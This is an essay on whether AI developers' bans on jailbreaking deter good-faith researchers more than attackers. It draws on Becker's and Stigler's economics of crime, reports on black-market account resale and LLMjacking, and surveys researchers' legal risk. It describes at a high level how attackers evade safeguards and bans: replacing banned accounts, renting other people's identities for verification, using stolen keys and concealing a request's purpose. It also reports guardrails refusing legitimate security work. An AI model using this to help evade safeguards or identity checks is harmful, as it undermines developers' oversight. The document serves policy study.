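# How selective deterrence affects who finds AI model vulnerabilities, and which ones

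## What is selective deterrence, and which flaws does it concern?

Selective deterrence occurs when a rule or penalty discourages some of the people it covers much more than others. AI developers forbid users to bypass their models' safeguards and punish those who try. Some researchers suspect that these punishments mostly stop people who would have reported the flaws they found, and have little effect on people who would have used them to do harm.

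Suppose a university researcher and an account reseller send the same forbidden request to the same chatbot. The researcher wants to see whether the model complies and, if it does, to tell the developer. The reseller sells access to the model through fake accounts and wants to know what customers will be able to get from it. The developer detects both requests and bans both accounts. The researcher may have needed that account for a year's work, while the reseller can switch to another one.

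Both halves of the story have real counterparts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe an artist who showed that the image generator Midjourney had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney suspended the artist's account again and again without giving reasons, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made new accounts hard to open. At the other end, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers of access to Claude, the company's family of models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and these services replace each account that Anthropic bans. (Anthropic was after rival laboratories that used the resellers to copy Claude's abilities, so the case is evidence about replacing accounts and tells us nothing about who finds flaws.)

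### Jailbreaks and misuse routes

Selective deterrence here concerns model vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone make an AI model behave in ways its developer meant to prevent. A leaked password or a security flaw in the developer's website is a different problem with its own long-established rules.

The best-known way to exploit a model vulnerability is a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. These safeguards include the model's training to refuse and often classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Many jailbreaks work only for a particular kind of request, while a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests.

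This difference mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government had learnt of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, publicly known software vulnerabilities, which other available models could find without a jailbreak. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had good reason to play the matter down. But according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a security specialist who had talked to technical staff on the case,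 also thought that the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

Fable 5 was back by July, when Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The grade is the sum of four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The last score is highest for a technique that anyone can find online and zero for one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential. The same jailbreak is therefore graded as less severe while only a trusted researcher has it, so the grade depends partly on who finds it first.

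Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak with the same result would rate zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A secret jailbreak is valuable to an attacker only while it provides help that the attacker can't easily get elsewhere.

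People can also misuse a model without jailbreaking it. A misuse route is any way to get harmful help from a model, whether or not the user breaks a safeguard. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one researcher who reached Claude from a country that Anthropic does not serve, using computers in the United States and an automatically generated account. Others hid what their work was for. Anthropic blocked them because of the concealment, without knowing whether any of them meant to make a weapon. In such a case, each request may look harmless on its own. Much of security testing is ambiguous in the same way, because a hired tester and a criminal may both ask for help breaking into a network, and they differ in whether they have permission.

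### How these flaws differ from software bugs

Most of what we know about who is first to find flaws comes from ordinary software, so we should be careful in applying it to language models. With a typical software bug, the same input crashes the same program every time. A language model normally draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, so a jailbreak can fail five times and succeed on the sixth. Finding one may take many attempts, which a developer's monitoring is designed to notice. It is also harder to be sure that a flaw is gone, because five refusals in a row are weak evidence.

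Different companies' models also tend to share vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, discusses flaws that affect many developers' models, so a conscientious finder has to report the same flaw several times. Ordinary software has shared bugs too (Log4Shell was in a component that many programs used), but AI models can share flaws even when competitors built them separately. Someone banned by one company can therefore sometimes still learn about its model by studying another company's.

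The flaws are also hard to patch completely. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. Its grading scale allows for jailbreaks with no near-term fix, because they exploit an ability that the model needs for legitimate work. In software, a good report usually leads to a patch that closes the hole for everyone who installs it, but a model's developer may know about a weakness and still be unable to remove it. Selective deterrence is a hypothesis about what defenders know, and lifting every ban would not solve the separate problem of fixing the flaws they know about.

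### The rules, and what happens to people who break them

A usage policy lists the uses a developer forbids. The terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account, make that list binding. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" and allow OpenAI to close the account of anyone who breaches the terms or the usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization".

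An attempt breaks the rule, whatever its purpose, unless the company has agreed to it beforehand. A good-faith researcher, meaning someone who tests a system to get its flaws fixed or known and takes care to avoid harm, therefore breaks it by testing without permission, just as a fraudster does. The reseller is in breach even before entering a prompt, because the same policy forbids unauthorised resale and the use of a new account to get round a ban.

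Enforcement is how a developer responds to breaches of its policy, and it usually starts with mild measures. The mildest is blocking an answer. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy, and it set Fable 5's classifiers cautiously, so that they stop many harmless requests. The next step is a warning. OpenAI sends warnings for several reasons, including attempts to circumvent its filters. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic bases warnings on the amount of violating activity across the customer's entire account, so one person's experiments can count against a whole laboratory. Anthropic may then slow, limit, suspend or permanently close an account, and it can put a whole organisation on hold.

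Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. In the same six months of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and the company reversed 42,000 bans. These figures don't show how many researchers were banned. They cover every kind of breach, including sign-ups from unsupported countries, and Anthropic does not publish how many bans were for jailbreaking or how many of the banned users were doing research.

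The last deterrent is a lawsuit. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, but let the company ask a court for an order against abuse of its services. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point to two American statutes that a developer could use against researchers, one on unauthorised access to computers and one on breaking technical locks around copyrighted works, though they acknowledge that applying the first to attacks on AI models is complicated. They also note that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's probing of the model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself in a commercial dispute, which is very different from suing an academic, but academics understandably noticed.

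The clearest example of a developer going to court over bypassed safeguards is a case against criminals. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, and two months later it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that used exposed credentials to get into customers' accounts, altered what the AI services would do, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. After a court let Microsoft seize one of the group's websites, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

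Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent, and the episode counts against the simple idea that penalties frighten only the well-behaved. The emails are decent evidence that the suit scared people, but it is less clear whether the suit made them stop, and Microsoft gives no figures on that.

### Who looks for flaws

Some people who find flaws in AI models have the developer's permission to look for them. Developers employ staff to attack their own models and invite outsiders to do the same before a launch. For Fable 5, the invited testers included the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. Other outsiders work under the standing rules of a bug bounty, which pays them for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Researchers can also submit suspected cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports.

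Academics often look for flaws without an invitation. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues credit outside researchers with finding a wide range of jailbreaks in released models, along with weaknesses in how models handle less widely spoken languages. Outside finders also include companies with large legal departments, such as Amazon, which raised the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak.

Hobbyists are far more numerous and much harder to classify. A forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had over 229,000 users when Reddit closed it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Most people in such a forum aren't really researchers or criminals. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues complain that many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, but the developer's staff can read even an irresponsible public post, just as attackers can.

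Criminals and states make up the rest. In the network that Microsoft sued, some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the customers needed no skill at finding flaws. OpenAI has banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who was working on covert influence campaigns. OpenAI also finds that hostile users may move between several AI models during one operation. This establishes that people with state connections misuse models, but not that they have a private store of jailbreaks, a stronger claim that outsiders can rarely check.

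Below, "defenders" means the developer and everyone who reports to it or works to reduce harm, from its own staff to public institutes. "Attackers" are people who want the harmful help or want to sell it.

### Models that need no account

All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model, which is not true of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own machine. A licence may still apply, but the developer has no account to suspend and sees none of the requests.

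Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because they could test them locally without risking a ban. Attackers can do the same, so bans cannot produce selective deterrence on open-weight models. A researcher deterred from testing a closed model can also test an open-weight one instead, and may find flaws that both share. However, closed models often sit behind classifiers that open-weight models lack, and the researcher cannot test those classifiers this way.

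### The hypothesis as three claims

People who worry about selective deterrence tend to state it in one breath. It is better to take it apart:

1. Enforcement deters good-faith researchers more than it deters attackers.
2. This changes who finds which flaws.
3. Attackers therefore know flaws that defenders do not.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2024. They wrote that without protection from suspension, "a mismatch can develop between malicious and non-malicious actors", because the risk of suspension discourages well-meaning actors from investigating vulnerabilities that malicious ones exploit. A shorter account by some of the same authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, uses "asymmetry" instead of "mismatch".

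The sentence comes from an argument for changing company policy, and its authors did not measure any mismatch. They relied on their own experience and informal talks with colleagues, and they admit that this sample leaves out researchers whom the rules deterred entirely. They also observe that OpenAI, whose models were among the most heavily tested, was often lax about enforcing its rules. The word "can" in their sentence seems about as strong as this evidence supports.

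Each claim can be true without the next. Bans might deter researchers much more than criminals without changing which flaws are found, if staff and invited testers look for the same flaws or if the deterred researchers find them on open-weight models. Or bans might change which flaws are found without leaving attackers with any that only they know about. A flaw that researchers stop looking for may go unfound, since most people who misuse a model want an answer, not to explore its weaknesses. An attacker who does find the flaw has to use it on the developer's servers, where it may not stay secret for long. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can study jailbreaks.

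Attackers could also be ahead for reasons unrelated to enforcement, such as being more numerous, more patient or better paid. In that case, defenders would be missing flaws that attackers know, and protecting researchers from bans would do little to change that.

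## Why would the same ban deter a researcher more than a criminal?

The claim that bans deter researchers more than attackers draws on a standard idea in the economics of crime. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time. Offenders act as they do "because their benefits and costs differ" from other people's, and they need not be greedier or bolder.

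Becker put the expected value of an offence into a formula:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is what the offender gains, in money or satisfaction, f is the punishment converted into money, and p is the chance of receiving it. U, or utility, is how much the person values a given sum. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the formula reduces to Y − pf. If that person has no better alternative, they offend when the benefit, Y, is greater than the chance of punishment times the loss, pf.

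The same ban can punish one person more than another, because f measures what the ban costs each person. Becker noted that a prison sentence of a given length generally costs more to someone who could have earned more outside.

A university researcher usually tests under a real name, may have years of work tied to one account, and has an employer who may object to a breach of contract. If the researcher finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, most of the benefit goes to the model's other users, who pay nothing for it. A reseller of access uses an invented identity, has no employer to answer to, and earns money from customers. Becker's model also allows for conscience, since people differ in how willing they are to break a rule. Some researchers will obey a usage policy simply because it is the policy.

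### A worked example

These figures are invented to illustrate the model. A ban would cost a researcher $50,000 in lost work, while finding the flaw would bring a private benefit of $5,000. A reseller would lose a $20 account and could make $500.

| Person | Chance of a ban | Loss from a ban | Expected loss | Private benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | Stops |
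| Reseller | 80% | $20 | $16 | $500 | Continues |
| Reseller, certain detection | 100% | $20 | $20 | $500 | Continues |
| Researcher, lax enforcement | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | Continues |

The reseller is four times as likely to lose the account but carries on anyway. Better detection doesn't help much, because even if the developer caught every attempt, the reseller would lose only $20 each time. The researcher gives up once the chance of a ban passes 10%, even if fixing the flaw would be worth $100,000 to the model's users, because the researcher doesn't count that benefit when deciding.

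In the last row, where researchers face a 5% chance of a ban, the model predicts that they will keep testing. Developers don't publish the real chance of a ban, so nobody can calculate the size of the effect from the theory. Researchers' beliefs about that chance may matter more than its true value.

Jailbreaking often takes many attempts, and each one adds to the risk that someone with a single account will lose it. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), a 1970 essay that builds on Becker's, gives the chance of at least one detection in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of detection for each offence. If the risk is 5% per session, a researcher who runs fifty sessions on one account has a 92% chance of losing it. A reseller who spreads fifty sessions over fresh accounts would expect to lose two or three accounts, at a cost of about $50.

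Attitudes to risk probably widen the gap between researchers and criminals. In Becker's model, people who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of being punished. For a researcher, a ban is an unlikely but very large loss, and a cautious person might avoid that risk even at favourable odds. A reseller with hundreds of accounts can treat bans as a business expense. Stigler similarly compares a professional criminal's arrest to a professional athlete's injury.

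In Becker's formula, the offender keeps the gain even after being punished. That fits a ban imposed after the model has answered, but a developer may also catch the reseller before the model gives any useful help. Each failed attempt then costs $20 and earns nothing. At 80% detection, the reseller loses four accounts on average for every success, or $80 for a $500 gain. Early detection can therefore deter the reseller when the penalty alone cannot, but only if it catches more than about 96% of attempts.

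For the same reason, a blocked answer may hurt an attacker, who wanted the answer, more than a researcher, who wanted to know whether the safeguard would hold. The block gives the researcher useful evidence that it did.

Many bans seem to come late. Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026) reports a Russian press estimate that Anthropic earned between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion, or 5–7% of its revenue, in January to September 2026 from customers it later blocked. Those customers evidently used their accounts a lot before they were blocked. They broke many different rules, however, and many may have wanted only a coding assistant in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve.

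### When every breach costs the same

Stigler adds to Becker's basic inequality that a penalty should rise with the seriousness of the offence. Otherwise, an offender has no reason to stop at a small one. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well take five thousand. Economists call the extra discouragement against committing a more serious offence marginal deterrence.

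Suppose a developer closes an account for any jailbreak attempt. A reseller who has already made one attempt loses nothing more by asking for something much worse, and has a reason to use the account as heavily as possible before the developer closes it. A researcher loses the account whether the test request is harmless or dangerous. Milder measures, such as warnings and temporary limits, restore some marginal deterrence if staff match them to the harm, but they do little against someone who abandons an account at the first warning.

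Mistaken bans also weaken deterrence. Stigler argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces how much offending adds to a person's risk of punishment. If a developer bans 2% of innocent users and 20% of those who test its safeguards, testing them raises a user's risk of a ban by only 18 percentage points.

Stigler also complains that enforcement agencies don't fully count the costs they impose on the people they regulate. The same could be true of AI developers. In the worked example, a ban destroys $50,000 worth of research, while the developer loses one subscription. Becker preferred fines to prison partly because a fine transfers money to someone else, while prison leaves both the prisoner and the public worse off. Banning a researcher is closer to prison, because nobody receives the lost work.

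### What a replacement account costs

The worked example depends heavily on the assumption that an account costs $20. Prices in the real account trade suggest this is a reasonable order of magnitude, and sometimes too high.

In a September 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, described the market for AI model access. According to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, sellers offered access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a top subscription priced at $200 a month would cost $6. Some sellers also guaranteed free replacement login details if the developer banned the first account, so a ban would do little to their customers beyond delaying them.

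Much of this access is stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who take over companies' cloud accounts and run language models on them, leaving the victims with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (2026) describes a case from the same research in which hackers sold unlimited access for $60 while their victim received a bill for almost $1 million. A ban here would fall on the company whose credentials the hackers stole. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) adds that stolen keys, the codes that let software use a model, free criminals from restrictions tied to their own identities.

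Other sellers get accounts without breaking into anything. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers who abuse free trials and unprotected customer-support bots. Some use stolen cards, or pay and then have the bank reverse the charge.

The larger resellers have their own suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes merchants who register accounts in bulk, services that provide foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, and card merchants who enable overseas payments. Technical specialists study Anthropic's software to see when its detection methods change. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Ibrahim Dagher, Kevin Xiao and Tal Feldman, 2026) found about six resellers in one Beijing office building, advertising openly and taking payment through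 ordinary Chinese apps.

A case that Just Security recounts shows how disposable these accounts are. Three Chinese AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A researcher could easily use that many exchanges in one project.

Few buyers of resold model access are looking for jailbreaks, and those who are may be disappointed, because cheap access is often poor. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 resale services and found many substituting other models. One service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model scored nearly 84%. A jailbreak found through such a service may therefore fail on the advertised model. Rapid7 also found the criminal market volatile and full of scams, so reliable access costs an attacker more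 than the advertised price.

### Can developers make attackers pay more?

Developers can raise the penalty above $20. Stigler points out that the authorities can discourage an offence by making it more expensive to commit, such as by making banknotes harder to counterfeit. Identity checks, payment blocks and device bans likewise make fake accounts more expensive to set up.

In the worked example, the reseller makes $500 and faces an 80% chance of a ban, so a replacement account would have to cost $625 before the ban deterred them. Identity checks don't seem to have raised the price nearly that far. Anthropic now requires some users to show photo identification and take a live selfie, but Tom's Hardware describes suppliers who recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks on a buyer's behalf. Sellers had already done something similar with Worldcoin, which identifies people by their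 irises, selling scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

According to the Russian tabloid Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), which relies on a Telegram channel, middlemen in November 2026 charged 4,000–5,000 roubles, probably well under $100, to verify a Claude account with someone else's documents. They paid a small fee to willing Tajik, Kyrgyz and Uzbek citizens they found on building sites and in factories. Buyers could still lose the account later. I wouldn't put much weight on one tabloid's prices, but they are consistent with the other evidence.

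Identity checks may even widen the gap between researchers and criminals. They raise the reseller's cost from perhaps $20 to perhaps $100, but a researcher who loses an account tied to a passport has no second passport to use, and an honest person won't rent a builder's passport. Life.ru reports that the checks also shut out Russians who live abroad permanently and had paid for their subscriptions.

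A better argument against the $20 limit is that accounts are not always separate. If a developer can link a reseller's accounts through shared payment details, devices or patterns of use, one careless request can expose all of them. A network of 20,000 accounts, about the size of the one Anthropic described, would be worth $400,000 at the example's price. ChinaTalk observes that these businesses become riskier to run as they grow. The limit holds only for attackers who keep their accounts separate, which takes skill and money.

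Lawsuits can remove the limit. If the reseller also faces a 1% chance of a $60,000 legal loss, the expected loss rises by $600 and the $500 sale is no longer worth making.

The best test so far is Microsoft's case against Storm-2139, its name for a group that resold its AI services. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the members of making thousands of harmful images. It relies on laws against hacking, breaking technical locks, trademark abuse and racketeering. Three of the users it targets don't appear to have made any forbidden images, so unauthorised access was enough for Microsoft to include them.

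The risk to an ordinary customer still looks small. The complaint covers seven users and doesn't give any of their real names. An informant told Microsoft's lawyers by email that a single resale service had more than 3,500 users, though nobody has confirmed that figure. Some members of the group reacted by blaming each other, and others by posting the lawyers' names, photographs and personal details online.

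There is better evidence that legal action can disrupt suppliers. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* covers Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. After Microsoft seized its infrastructure, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. In another case, in February 2026, an Egyptian court imposed prison sentences of two to three years on members of a group that sold kits for stealing passwords. Microsoft is reporting its own successes here, and neither group was selling jailbreaks. Still, a 60% fall is large, and having fewer suppliers should raise the price of accounts for every attacker who buys them.

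The same laws could frighten researchers more than criminals. Two of the statutes in Microsoft's complaint are the ones Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues feared developers might use against researchers. An American academic with an office and a staff web page is much easier to sue than a man in Iran using an alias, even if developers have far less reason to sue the academic.

### Attackers with something to lose

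Professional resellers are an extreme case. Many people who misuse a model do it from their everyday account, with their own bank card and a long conversation history. Suppose one of them values the account at $200, faces a 20% chance of a ban, and would get $10 worth of amusement or advantage from a forbidden answer. The expected loss of $40 exceeds the gain, so the ban deters this person just as it deters the researcher.

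Casual misusers may also give up when a model first refuses, without thinking about bans. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, found encouraging signs in criminal forums that safeguards limit new kinds of harm. If casual misusers greatly outnumber professionals, bans could prevent much misuse while barely deterring the people most likely to build a business on jailbreaks.

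Not all researchers resemble the one in the example, either. A hobbyist who tests from a throwaway account risks as little as a reseller, while an employee who misuses a company account may risk their job. Under the model, the ban's deterrent effect should differ most between academics who work under their own names and professionals who buy accounts in bulk, and it may hardly differ between amateur researchers and amateur criminals.

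## Does enforcement keep good-faith researchers from testing models?

By Becker's reasoning, a researcher who works under a real name and depends on one account would often decide that testing a model isn't worth the risk of a ban. There is little evidence on whether researchers actually avoid testing AI models, but there is more on security research in general, where people have complained about legal threats for decades.

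### The first account, from 2024

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of the most popular systems forbade much of the work that had uncovered model vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Several companies paid for reports of flaws and promised not to sue the people who sent them in, but these promises covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Only Google and Inflection gave any justification to users who lost their accounts, and they found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

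"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney each suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't count the cases or judge what the researchers were doing when they lost access.

They do describe one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist after the plagiarism finding. The company gave no refunds, so the bans quickly cost hundreds of dollars. It also changed its terms to warn anyone who knowingly infringes copyright and costs it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Midjourney seems to have been punishing an unwelcome finding, but the case is a poor example of selective deterrence because attackers have little use for a copyright problem.

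Bans may also affect people who are never banned. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, then copy whatever seemed safe. If so, a few suspensions could delay a lot of work.

The paper's informal sample leaves out anyone the rules scared away entirely, so it could understate the deterrent. It could also overstate it, because the paper was part of a campaign for a change in policy, and people with a grievance are more likely to join such a campaign. Nobody can tell from this sample which bias is larger.

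### Have the rules changed since?

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six of the same companies a few months later and interviewed researchers. They left out Meta because anyone can download its models. They judge that enforcement rates "seem to be quite low". Their evidence of suspensions comes from Longpre and colleagues, so the two reports aren't independent evidence on that point.

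They also give an example of developers switching off bans when it suited them. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a public testing event at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The organisers gave participants secure laptops and a procedure for reporting flaws, and inappropriate prompts would not trigger bans. Outside the event, Anthropic donated usage to an American programme for academic researchers, but the donation did not cover research on model safety.

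Some rules have since become more favorable to researchers. After reading a draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue to cover some research on model safety. Anthropic, where Longpre and colleagues had found no appeals process, now reverses some bans on appeal. X, the social network that hosts the chatbot Grok, has tightened its rules instead. According to PiunikaWeb, X's terms from 15 January 2026 expressly forbid "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls, and users who break that clause can lose their accounts.

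The largest change is vetted access, which gives approved security specialists models that refuse less often. Alexander Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) describes two such programmes, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Some specialists complained that even after approval, the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. An employee of a smartphone component maker that had not joined either programme said the model stopped working as soon as it recognised a security task. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* also reports that guardrails now hinder legitimate defenders.

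Vetted-access programmes help people who use a model to find flaws in other software. Antipov lists tasks that OpenAI permits, including analysing malware, reverse engineering programs and checking patches. None of the listed tasks involves attacking the model's own safeguards. A researcher who wants to jailbreak the model still needs separate permission, so these programmes have done less to help people test models than one might expect from the name.

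### What researchers say about legal risk

The most detailed recent study of deterrence covers computer research in general. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risk in Britain or the United States, and eight professionals who support them. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of researchers, reports in its summary, *Above the Parapets*, that the interviews totaled 54 hours and took place between November 2024 and January 2026.

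Interviewees named contract law as a source of risk far more often than anti-hacking laws, which get most of the attention in this debate. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) explains that essential research often risks breaching the terms of service of the system under study. One interviewee argued unprompted that deterrence is selective, remarking that real adversaries won't stop just because the terms of service tell them to.

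Some interviewees had abandoned projects, kept quiet about findings or avoided whole areas of research. One "pulled the talk" from a conference, according to disclose.io. Others continued despite the risk, often because they felt a duty to report what they had found. Legal threats were expensive and disruptive even when their basis was doubtful and the company never followed up. One lawyer said that a vendor would often back down once the researcher had a lawyer, which suggests that many of these threats work mainly on people who don't have one.

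The study's most worrying finding is stockpiling, in which researchers keep the flaws they find to themselves for fear of legal consequences. These researchers have tested the models, but the people who could fix the flaws never hear about them. Stockpiled flaws then attract buyers and thieves. Three interviewees said they had been offered life-changing money for the flaws they had found and for their silence, and in some cases they couldn't identify who was making the offer. One of them, who came from a poor neighbourhood, thought hard about the offer and says they turned it down.

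If such a sale went through, fear of the law would have given an attacker knowledge of a flaw that defenders lacked, as the hypothesis predicts. But the study documents offers and no sales. disclose.io writes that stockpiling is happening "at scale", but interviews with 36 people can't establish that. Park's call for volunteers, *Research on legal risk experiences*, asked for people who had experienced legal risk or at least had to think seriously about it. A sample that Park and Thomas recruited this way is useful for learning how deterrence works, but it can't show what share of all researchers the law deters, and they don't claim that it does.

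### An attempt to measure the chill

In 2017, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego tried to measure the law's "chilling effect" on research, which software companies had argued rested on anecdotes. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* combined an experiment on companies with a survey of researchers.

For the experiment, two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer software and electronics, such as printers, drones and smart toys, asking each for permission to test one of its products. The analysis excluded companies that may never have received the request and a few that insisted on a phone call, which left 53. The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028).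 The gap remains when the excluded companies are counted, with permission from 13 of 38 companies for the academics and 2 of 37 for the independent researchers.

Of the 15 companies that gave permission, 13 set conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published report. While the experiment was being set up, two academics and one independent researcher agreed to take part and then withdrew. Two of the three said they feared retribution from companies.

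For the survey, the authors invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists and got usable answers from 110 who said they studied vulnerabilities. They wanted to avoid leading anyone towards a complaint about lawyers, so they mixed the question they cared about with four decoys. Each person rated five possible reasons for having decided not to study a product:

- it wasn't popular enough
- it might have brought legal trouble
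- they lacked data
- they lacked computing equipment
- it would have taken too long

Of the 110 respondents, 38% agreed or strongly agreed that legal worries had kept them from studying a particular target, while 36% strongly disagreed. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to strongly agree with this reason as with the average decoy reason.

About half of those surveyed said they had feared legal action at some point, and just over half of that group, or about a quarter of all respondents, had dropped or changed a project because of it. About 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court. One respondent had "sat on a vuln for a decade", an early case of stockpiling.

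These numbers are the best available, but they are rough. Only 8% of those invited gave usable answers, and people who had received threats may have been more eager to reply. Some answers were also inconsistent. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also said that legal concerns had put them off a target. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues warn that researchers may drop a project for several reasons and be unable to separate them, even in their own minds. A mailing list for people who study vulnerabilities also won't reach anyone who gave up the idea of studying them before starting.

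### How well do these findings fit AI?

The finding about contracts applies most directly, since usage policies forbid jailbreaking. Gizmodo reports a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, in which some researchers avoided any product that made them accept terms of service, while others thought the terms unenforceable and went ahead. AI researchers are probably split in a similar way.

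Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked about lawsuits and lawyers' letters, whereas Longpre and colleagues report suspended accounts, so the 38% figure is a poor guide to how many people AI bans deter. It could be too high, because a ban does much less damage than a lawsuit. It could also be too low, because a ban takes a developer far less effort, which makes it more likely, and can come without any warning.

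Enforcement can also come earlier when researchers test a hosted AI model than when they test a product they own. Someone who buys a printer can take it apart at home, and the manufacturer may not find out until the results are published. The risk therefore falls mostly on publication, and a nervous researcher can do the work and then decide what to reveal. The developer of a hosted AI model receives every prompt and can ban a researcher after the first suspicious one, which may stop the research before it has produced anything. This should make unfinished research more common with AI models than with software, and stockpiled vulnerabilities less common. Stockpiled jailbreaks probably also lose value sooner, since developers keep replacing their models.

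The difference between academics and independents seems likely to carry over too. Researchers who spoke with Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. Some outsiders never heard back about their applications. Independent researchers with throwaway accounts may have less to lose, but they are also less likely to get permission and have no university lawyers to support them.

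### Bans for taking apart a television

In October 2026 OpenAI banned several users who had been reverse engineering household devices, which was legal and fairly harmless. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made it easy to have an AI coding agent figure out how a device's software worked. People used it to revive gadgets that their makers had abandoned and to remove ads from their televisions.

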